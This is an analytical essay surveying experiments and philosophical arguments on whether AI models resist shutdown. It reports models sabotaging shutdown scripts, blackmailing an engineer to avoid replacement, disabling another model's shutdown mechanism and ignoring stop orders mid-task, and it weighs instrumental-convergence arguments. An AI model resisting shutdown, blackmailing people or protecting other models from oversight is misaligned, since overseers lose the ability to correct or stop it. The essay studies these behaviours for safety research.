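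Thorstad does not find this very surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. Palisade then told them to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when Palisade told it that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, and its rate fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports resistance as high as 97 per cent despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. That figure presumably comes from another version of the prompt, as Palisade varied the instruction's wording and placement.

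Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports their test of this idea in a similar environment. They counted a model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

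| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

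None of the models resisted when threatened with being wiped, although at least some should have if they valued survival for its own sake. Gemini did not resist in any of 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance is probably below about 0.3 per cent. The last row shows that the models stopped resisting once they had nothing left to finish. These results support the idea that the models resisted shutdown to complete their tasks. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival that a clear instruction can outweigh, as Google DeepMind acknowledges.

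The models may also have doubted that the threat was real. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the original version, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Gemini failed to comply less often after an advance instruction, but its reasoning included this possibility in 89 per cent of those failures.

A reader objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. In the reader's view, the models did work out that shutdown would stop them from achieving their goal, but they gave explicit instructions more weight. One of the investigators replied that protecting the current task differs from a general tendency, left by training, to stay in operation whenever possible. The experiment gave evidence only of task protection. The reader thought the two were effectively the same, because a more capable model would notice that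 staying on is useful for many more tasks.

They agree that the behaviour is a means to an end and disagree mainly about how far it will spread. A useful further test would be to tell the models that another system will finish the maths problems just as well. If a model resists shutdown only so that the problems get solved, it should then accept shutdown even without an instruction to allow it.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

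Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested something close to this in a more dramatic setting. The first version of the experiment, in May 2025, used Claude Opus 4. As Fortune (2025) describes it, the model learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and had prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Anthropic reported that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any.

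*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) extended the experiment to 16 models from several companies. In one version, the model had a goal such as serving American interests, the company had adopted a conflicting goal, and an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

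The researchers then varied the models' reasons for misbehaving. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the threat of replacement was enough to cause harmful behaviour without a conflict of goals, but the models behaved ethically when neither was present. Some models used blackmail even when the emails said the replacement would share their goal.

That last result is hard to explain if survival is only a means, because the goal would still have been pursued without the model. It fits better with a learned end or a copied goal. But a model might also doubt the assurance that its goal would be pursued, or fail to think through what that implies. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it had written that it was a test. This counts somewhat against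 the idea that the model was knowingly acting out a story, though what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

Other evidence suggests that the goal matters more than the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found the risk of a model scheming or committing sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of achieving a goal.

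The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to write fiction. In the main experiment of *Survive at All Costs* (2026), models had to choose between two strategies and give both the thoughts they would show to users and their "true inner thoughts". A model may respond to such a request by writing about an AI with a secret, regardless of what would otherwise have guided its choice.

### Whether the models learned it from stories

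Anthropic later concluded that its models had largely copied this behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour in safety training, or it might have spread from other training, such as training in useful skills. The third explanation, which the paper favours, is that safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so it gave Claude little guidance about what to do when working alone with access to a company's email. Claude instead treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

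In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. A new name doesn't change what the AI would lose by being replaced, so the difference is hard to explain if the model was calculating how best to reach its goal. It would make sense if safety training had shaped a character called Claude and left the model's idea of other AI characters mostly unchanged.

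Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on fiction about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Training also worked better when the examples explained the assistant's ethical reasons for its behaviour. When the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, without the reasons, its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. With the reasons included, it fell to about 3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, had a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests of this kind, though the team warns that other situations could still cause harmful behaviour.

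In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed the behaviour on online writing in which AI systems are villains that want to survive. But the success of stories about well-behaved machines as a treatment doesn't show that this was the cause. The stories could equally have counteracted a motive that came from somewhere else, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

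The reasoning that the models wrote before blackmailing someone doesn't settle this either. One wrote that it had to act because decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests. This clearly treats survival as a means to another goal, but a fictional AI in that position would probably say the same thing, so the model may have copied the reasoning from fiction along with the behaviour.

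A better test is to remove the suspect texts before training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the texts about AI in their training data. They then had each model choose between two actions in thousands of described situations. The bad option, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always one that would be useful for many goals. The table shows how often each model chose it on two sets of questions. The team had written extra training texts for the first set, which two of the models were trained on, but none for the second.

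| What the model read about AI | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories and articles about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories and articles about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made the bad choice less common, which is direct evidence for copying. But the questions also covered deception and flattery, so the result is only weak evidence about survival in particular. Random guessing would produce the bad option half the time, so the 45 per cent figure may partly reflect a small model answering at random. The filtered training data also still included plenty of text about people who want to live, and removing all of it would mean removing most literature.

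It is also unclear how much of the effect lasts. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about good AI. But the model trained on text about bad AI now also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on the same documents, then using reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The documents still affected the model's multiple-choice answers about similar situations but made little consistent difference in more realistic tests.

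Blackmail was a partial exception. The model trained on documents about good AI did better than the one trained on documents about bad AI, but both did better than a model trained on neither. If stories about bad AI cause blackmail, training a model on more of them should not improve its behaviour. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the subject of good and bad AI behaviour more salient to the model.

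AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. That seems true of ordinary use, but Kutasov and colleagues were explaining Claude's behaviour in a situation that its safety training had hardly covered. To decide between these views, researchers could remove only texts about machines that resist shutdown from the pretraining data, train a much more capable model on the rest, and repeat the blackmail experiment.

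Copying human writing may also explain why models sometimes protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of good relations. The prompts did not stress any goal. A drive to survive, whether as a means or as an end, gives a model no obvious reason to save another one, but human writing is full of loyalty to friends. The model may instead have treated destroying a useful system as wrong. Repeating the test with a useful program that can't converse in place of the friendly model would help to distinguish these explanations.

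### Whether reward training adds to it

According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding could be part of the cause. A model rewarded only for finishing a task may learn to get around whatever stops it. Staying in operation might become an end in itself, as collecting keys apparently did for the agent in the maze. Yufei He and colleagues (2025) likewise expected models trained directly by reinforcement learning to pursue instrumental goals more than models trained on human preferences do.

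A comparison in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. The researchers counted the cases in which a model rejected the change when answering as the current system but recommended it when answering as the new one.

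Thirteen of the models did this more than 40 per cent of the time. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning and 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, but 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models were not always more consistent, since the older GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3 per cent.

Two of the models were versions of Qwen3-30B built on the same pretrained model. The version trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length had a rate of 33 per cent, against 77 per cent for the other. If reward training instilled a desire to survive, we would expect the opposite. However, turning off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B produced a similar difference, raising its rate from 42 to 86 per cent. The reduction may therefore come from thinking before answering and have little to do with what the model learned from reward.

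The result is also evidence against the idea that models protect themselves as a calculated means to another goal, because more time to think should make a model better at finding reasons to protect itself. But the test may measure something other than a wish to survive. An employee will usually argue for keeping the current staff, but will argue for hiring someone new when applying for a job. The models may likewise have been arguing for whichever role they were given. Researchers could check this by having a model represent a brand of printer, which has no survival at stake.

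The results also depended on the model's self-concept. The bias weakened when the prompt described the new system as a continuation of the old one and strengthened when it described the new system as a competitor. A person can't easily regard a successor as herself, but a model could identify with its parameters, the character it plays or a single conversation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* points out that developers' rules against self-serving behaviour don't specify which of these counts as the self.

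### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

Most of these experiments use artificial situations. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in models available up to mid-2025. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence is positive but has serious limitations. They had little confidence that any of the studies' results would carry over to real use.

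Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested models under more ordinary conditions. They took records of software work, some from standard tests and some from sessions with real developers, and inserted a message telling the AI to stop. They tested seven recent models with six messages at ten points in each record, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could use a digital signature to check whether the message came from someone with authority.

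The table shows how often the models failed to stop during command-line tasks, with and without the signature system. In a separate test, the team hid 32 unauthorised stop messages in files and other data that each model read. The right response was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signatures | Failed to stop, without signatures | Wrongly stopped for a hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|
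| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned messages telling it to stop but obeyed all the signed ones. It had apparently ignored the messages because it doubted who had sent them. If it had been trying to survive, proof that the order was genuine would have given it no reason to obey. The signature system also came with clearer instructions about how to stop, which may account for some of the improvement.

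Palisade's high rates did not recur in the newer OpenAI and xAI models, but the two experiments differ too much to show whether the models had changed or the test was easier. Running Palisade's maths test on GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 would show which.

The remaining failures mostly concerned the work. Biyani and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave for not stopping. In the command-line tasks, 39 per cent of these responses called the request suspicious, 22 per cent put the task first, and others said that the work was nearly done. Kimi K3 confirmed that one order was genuine but still asked for a delay because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. When told in another message that its computing budget was nearly gone, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". None of the main categories was a wish to go on existing, although a remainder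 of 8 to 17 per cent could include some such answers, and many responses gave no reason.

One of the messages resembles a devaluation test, because it made finishing the task worthless by telling the model that the team had cancelled it and would not use the model's changes. With the signature system in place, models failed to stop least often after this message in all three sets of records. During the developer sessions, they failed to stop in 0.3 per cent of cases after a cancellation and 2.7 per cent after a plain order to stop. A model that had come to value running for its own sake, or was copying a machine that tries to stay alive, should have resisted both about equally. The models seem to have kept going mainly because they had work to finish. But stopping a programming session is a mild threat to a system whose conversations all end anyway, so the test is weaker evidence of how a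 model would respond to deletion.

### Looking for the motive inside the agent

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, argues that behaviour alone cannot reliably show whether survival is an agent's goal in itself or only a means to another goal. He compares simple agents that move around a grid. One kind tries to stay alive as long as possible, while the other tries to collect reward and stays alive only because that helps.

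A small neural network learns statistical patterns from records of the agents' behaviour. Altman then measures how hard it is to divide the network's internal description of each agent into two independent halves. The measure comes from quantum physics but is calculated on an ordinary computer. He hypothesises that survival will be spread throughout the description if it is the agent's final goal, and easier to separate out if it is only a means to another goal.

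The method correctly classified all the agents in the main test, 30 of each kind. But it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of a group of control agents with highly irregular behaviour, and agents that imitated a survival goal could partly fool it. Four simpler analyses of the same records found no useful difference between the two kinds of agent.

I also doubt that the method detects anything beyond behaviour, as Altman hopes it does. The network learns only from records of each agent's situations, actions and rewards, so two agents with identical records would get identical scores. It must therefore be detecting some difference in what the agents did. To test it on language models, researchers would first need models whose motives they already know. They could train one model by rewarding it for staying in operation and another by rewarding it only for finishing tasks, then check whether the method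 can tell them apart in situations where both behave the same way.

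## What the human answer implies for an AI trained by reward

Researchers can only test existing models, so people often argue from the human case to predict whether later systems will resist being switched off. They have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### The reassuring argument

Zador and LeCun published the best-known argument that machines will not care about surviving in 2019, as Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and they think it no more creates a desire to dominate than horns do. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that goal into their nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

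1. Natural selection gave people and other animals their drive to survive.
2. Developers do not make AI systems by natural selection.
3. Intelligence does not supply a goal by itself.
4. Therefore, an AI system will have no drive to survive unless someone gives it one.

The conclusion does not follow. Camels evolved to conserve water. A hiker lacks that adaptation, but she carries water into the desert because she knows she will need it. Zador and LeCun would also have to show that a machine cannot come to protect itself through similar foresight.

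Russell attacked this gap with his coffee-fetching robot, which has a reason to stay on even though it did not evolve. Elliot Olds, another participant in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, gave a more realistic example. An AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from earning. Russell and Olds could accept everything Zador and LeCun say about evolution and still make these arguments.

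Much of the article is about dominance, which is different from the drive to avoid death. Zador and LeCun point out that orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and that the females do not seek dominance. But an orangutan that does not seek dominance still avoids predators such as tigers.

In the debate, Zador said that a robot that kills people to make sure it can deliver coffee is like someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a correct but strange answer. He added that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers want to prevent that too. By then, their disagreement had moved from whether the robot would have a reason to protect itself to how it would do so.

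### Can developers remove the motive?

LeCun mostly accepted that such a motive could arise, but he thought it would be easy to control. He first argued that the motive ends once the coffee is delivered, which is right if the task has a clear end and the robot knows it has reached it. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that it delivered the coffee, and could raise this to 99.9 per cent by staying on to check. Staying on is worth 0.009 of a delivery, so a penalty of 0.01 of a delivery for using electricity would be enough to make it switch off. Olds's trading system has no such end point, because it can always make more money.

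LeCun agreed that open-ended goals were dangerous without safeguards, and he compared those safeguards to the brakes on a car. The coffee robot gains 0.1 by disabling the person at the switch, so a penalty of 0.2 for doing that would stop it, but the robot might lock the door instead. Richard Mallah, who also took part, argued that there are too many such cases for developers to write a rule for each.

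LeCun replied that developers could add rules as problems appeared, just as governments pass laws. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks once it saw the bad effects. Russell thought this example supported his side, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. He also cited fossil-fuel companies, which he said foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against attempts to stop it.

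Facebook's software had no way to oppose a new objective, but the oil companies could plan and had something to lose. This difference matters for shutdown. A trading system that understood that its developers were about to retrain it to give money away would also have something to lose, because it would earn less if it let them.

Russell himself proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Thorstad explains why a shutdown request would then carry information. Suppose a machine estimates that continuing will do 10 points of good, but assigns a 0.1 per cent chance to causing a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing is worth about 9 points. If a worried engineer asks it to stop, the machine might raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to 2 per cent. Continuing is then worth −10.2, so shutting down is better. This works only if the machine gives weight to the disaster.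 The coffee robot gives it none, so the request is only evidence that someone is about to press the switch.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. His evidence was that orangutans do not try to dominate each other, though solitary animals may have little to gain from dominance. Paul Brand's patients, who ignored warnings of injury when they were busy, are better evidence for his claim. But people also endure months of nausea from chemotherapy in order to live. The strength of an instrumental goal is the strength of the goal it serves multiplied by the difference it makes to achieving that goal. It gives way only if something else matters more, and nothing else matters to a robot rewarded only for coffee. LeCun's claim is therefore reassuring only if developers have already built in a competing safeguard.

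The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, trying to summarise the dispute, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting machines' values right, but that Russell would not.

### Goals that apply only while the machine is running

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has more recently defended the reassuring view in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts to avoid being disconnected. Boudry thinks people who expect real machines to act this way are imagining goals like those of an evolved animal, which persist in every situation. A chess program, for example, tries to win, but it has never resisted being unplugged just before checkmate.

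A simpler explanation for the chess program's indifference to being unplugged is that it represents only the board and can only make chess moves, so it can neither foresee an unplugging nor prevent one. A system that can read its developers' emails and edit files may be able to do both.

Boudry recommends giving machines goals that apply only while they are running and that remain subject to further instructions. The first condition alone does not rule out an incentive to keep running. An agent that earns 1 point for every step it runs meets this condition, but it still earns more by running longer.

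Developers would instead have to stop the agent from preferring longer runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) have tried this in simple grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. As Thorstad describes the method, they compare the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, so a short run can score as well as a long one. They also train it to make all available lengths equally likely. Their measure of this is

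Neutrality = −Σ *P*(*l*) log₂ *P*(*l*)

where *P*(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each is equally likely. The agents learned to do nearly as well as possible on both measures.

Such an agent has no reason to fight for extra time, but it also wastes opportunities. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent always chooses the long run, while the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins. Thorstad thinks this loss is worth accepting only if there is good evidence that shutdown resistance is a serious problem.

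Boudry also suggests telling the machine that any resistance to shutdown will reduce its reward to zero. How well this works depends on how often developers detect resistance. If the coffee robot has only one cup to deliver, obeying is worth 0.9 and undetected resistance is worth 1, so a detection rate above 10 per cent removes the incentive. The robot with daily deliveries can raise the value of its future from 5.3 to 10 by resisting, so developers would have to catch it at least 47 per cent of the time. The threat would not deter a machine that expects mostly negative rewards, because a reward of zero would be an improvement.

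In the discussion Human Progress published with the essay, a reader objected that Palisade's experiments had already shown models resisting shutdown. Boudry answered that the same models complied when the wording changed, which he took as a sign of role-play rather than a stable drive. But an instrumental motive should also change with the situation, as it did when Google DeepMind let models finish their task first. Changes in behaviour therefore support his reading only when the new wording leaves the model's task and instructions the same. He conceded that a system able to take over the world would have genuine goals, but denied that greater intelligence would automatically produce such a system.

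### Could AI systems evolve a survival drive after all?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems undergo natural selection because they differ from one another, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. He expects competition between companies to favour selfish systems that protect themselves.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection can resemble natural selection to different degrees. Engineers choose which systems to copy, borrow ideas from competitors and redesign whole components at once. Boudry and Friederich compare this to breeding dogs or cattle, which can favour docile animals even when breeders compete ruthlessly. They agree with Hendrycks only about systems that escape human control and reproduce by themselves, which could evolve to resist being switched off.

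But breeders can select only for what they notice. A company that keeps whichever model finishes the most tasks may also be keeping the one best at getting around interruptions. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave out instrumental convergence, so their paper doesn't answer Russell.

### How much instrumental convergence can predict

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped popularize the idea of instrumental convergence, stated it fairly cautiously. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), he says that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would still "care instrumentally to some degree" about it under a fairly wide range of conditions. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has since argued that randomly chosen desires produce only biases in an agent's choices, including a bias towards those that leave more choices later.

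Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that something would help an agent achieve many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

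He then criticises a theorem that Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simplified case, a far-sighted agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards, so most reward functions favour staying on.

Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents should now choose to enter this network. If they would, developers have an easy way to make machines safe. But if an intelligent agent would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, we can predict little about its behavior from the number of states.

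Thorstad also doubts that counting reward functions shows which ones training will produce. He would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. A value function that swaps those two preferences is mathematically possible, but it is not just luck that he lacks it.

These are good objections to the counting argument, but they don't affect the coffee robot, because Russell chose a single goal and worked out what follows from it. Thorstad's evidence that training produces more decent goals is that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it would act.

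*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the best reply to this kind of scepticism, answering Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals are picked at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one choice leaves open every option that another does, and more, no such agent can do worse by taking it. Staying on often meets this condition, since a running machine can usually shut down later but a machine that is off can't restart itself. Staying on doesn't meet the condition when it means fighting the engineers, because the agent then loses the option of having cooperated.

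Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices in this way. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. The table shows how much each choice is worth to two agents.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
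| Hates one outcome (worth 0) and likes the rest (worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (worth 1) and is indifferent to the rest (worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing its goals. For example, a machine whose main goal is to avoid one disaster may best achieve it by switching itself off. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a realistic chance of gaining near-total power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

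Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and Thorstad does not deny that staying on is often useful. The evidence for catastrophe is much weaker than the evidence that a machine with unfinished work will sometimes have a reason to avoid shutdown.

### What the human case adds

If the human drive to avoid death is innate, that supports the first premise of the reassuring argument but doesn't fix the gap Russell found. It might still be slightly reassuring, because if people needed a separate survival drive even though they can plan, planning alone may not protect them well. But small children plan badly, and those who died left no descendants, so the drive might have evolved mainly to get people through childhood.

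If the drive is learned, people are an example of what Russell fears. Their reward function responds to sugar and pain but contains nothing about death, and most of them come to want to live anyway. Developers who leave survival out of an AI system's reward function would be doing what evolution did, and the system might still come to want to survive.

How well the human example predicts what a machine will do depends on how people learn to avoid death. If children learn to fear death from pain and suffocation, as in Byrnes's model, a machine without those sensations could not learn the fear that way. If people reason that death would interrupt their plans, any machine with long-term plans could reach the same conclusion. And if people copy the fear from others, a machine trained on human writing could copy it too.

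### Can developers choose the drives?

Cannell thinks capable machines can't avoid having a motive to survive. Few tasks outside video games come with a score, so an agent rewarded only for its final goal might never receive enough reward to learn anything. It therefore needs a general drive such as curiosity or empowerment, which he groups together. An agent that wants to keep its options open will avoid being shut down. He considers these drives completely unsafe by themselves and would add something like human altruism.

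Byrnes agrees that a learner needs curiosity, at least early on, but thinks developers will add whatever other drives they want. In his example, a developer called Alice rewards her AI for satisfying its curiosity and for increasing her bank balance. Humans have no innate drive that corresponds to the second reward. Cannell accepts that someone could build such a system but thinks it would end badly, because once the AI was more capable than people, its best strategy would be to seize the account.

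Byrnes and Cannell would both expect Alice's system to resist shutdown. They would probably disagree about a system that has no long-term task and no longer receives a curiosity reward. On Byrnes's account, it has little reason to keep running, while on Cannell's, it would still try to preserve its future options.

Curiosity and empowerment may also affect survival differently. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for discoveries at the first step, and this reward falls by 10 per cent at each later step because there is less left to learn. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on is worth 5.3 points at the start but only 0.6 after 20 steps. A reward for empowerment need not shrink this way, because an agent that fully understands its surroundings can still have many options.

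Byrnes has since argued that people are a poor guide to how such machines would behave. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he attributes much of human decency to an innate *Approval Reward*, which makes people feel good when they imagine that others would approve of what they are doing. He thinks it also supports long-term plans, because someone saving for a car feels proud today, before she buys it.

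If Byrnes is right, a man may take his blood-pressure tablets partly because he likes to think of himself as sensible. Human prudence would then be weaker evidence about how a machine that only calculates consequences would behave. Byrnes expects future agents trained by reward to lack Approval Reward unless developers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Rewarding a robot whenever someone notices it obeying a rule would not be enough, because the robot might learn only to get people to notice.

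### Four ways of training a machine

The table shows what each of the five answers predicts if machines acquire the motive in the same way as people. The last two columns cover systems that receive a further signal in addition to an ordinary reward for completing tasks. Every row except the one on copied goals describes a system that has not learned from human writing.

| Why people avoid death | Reward for short tasks | Reward for long, open-ended tasks | Added curiosity reward | Added penalty for damage |
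|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in alarms | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Avoids damage but accepts a harmless shutdown |
| Built-in fear of death | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Avoids damage but accepts a harmless shutdown |
| Means to other goals | Resists until the task is done | Resists while work remains | Also resists while there is more to discover | Avoids damage, and may seek shutdown if it expects more penalty than reward |
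| Learned end | Resists little, if at all | Resists, and continues for a while after the work is cancelled | Resists, and continues for a while after the curiosity reward stops | May resist even a harmless shutdown if shutdowns in training usually followed damage |
| Copied goal | Depends on what it has read | Depends on what it has read | Depends on what it has read | Depends on what it has read |

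The first two rows are the same because none of these set-ups penalizes the prospect of shutdown. To create a built-in fear, a developer would have to add such a penalty deliberately.

The clearest way to tell a means from a learned end would be to interrupt a long task with a cancellation message like the one Biyani and colleagues used.

Makers of expensive robots have a commercial reason to use a damage penalty. With such a penalty, a robot whose training runs usually end in a crash may learn to treat shutdown itself as a bad sign, much as a child might learn to fear the thought of dying because it leads to thoughts of being burnt. Regularly switching off undamaged robots during training should make this less likely.

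### Where the comparison with people is weakest

A human life is one long episode, but developers often train AI systems in short ones. A system working on a mathematics problem may receive its reward when it answers, and nothing that happens afterwards affects that reward. It therefore has no direct incentive to survive until the next problem.

This is less reassuring if Byrnes is right about Approval Reward. His example is an 18-year-old who decides to become a doctor in 15 years' time. She has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can motivate her. If feelings of pride that arrive within seconds can sustain a 15-year plan, short-term rewards do not guarantee short-term goals. But for an AI to work this way, its reward would have to respond to what the system is thinking, and Byrnes says that the reward functions in today's research almost never do.

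Copies and backups matter even more. Nobody can restore a dead person, but a developer can switch off one copy of a model while thousands of others keep running. A coffee robot working alone gains 0.1 by preventing a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, but only 0.005 if a second robot will complete 95 per cent of interrupted deliveries. A replacement that serves tea would not help get the coffee delivered. A machine could therefore accept the loss of one copy and still resist retraining, which would change the goals of every copy.

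Developers can shut a system down many times, restart it and reward it for cooperating. Evolution had no equivalent, because people can't practise dying. This advantage is useful only if training includes shutdown.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) studied whether a trained agent would avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Their model, as Thorstad describes it, treats every reward function that fits the agent's training as equally likely to be the one it learned. In the new situation, the agent can shut down or enter states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those states produces a function that favours carrying on. If there are nine such states, at most one reward function in ten favours shutdown.

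Thorstad objects that learners generalise. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino snake either, even if she has never seen one. He is probably right that the possible reward functions are not equally likely, but nobody knows how far an agent will generalise from one kind of shutdown to another. Thorstad supports giving systems plenty of experience with shutdown requests during training.

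Children imitate people but also feel pain and hunger from birth, whereas language models imitate people before they receive any reward for completing tasks. A model may therefore pick up the human aversion to death from text, whether that aversion is innate or learned in people. It may also pick up human habits of cooperation, and Byrnes accepts that today's models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. But he expects human-level AI to come from agents trained mainly by reward, not from language models. If he is right, the cooperative behaviour of current models is little evidence of how those agents will respond to being switched off.
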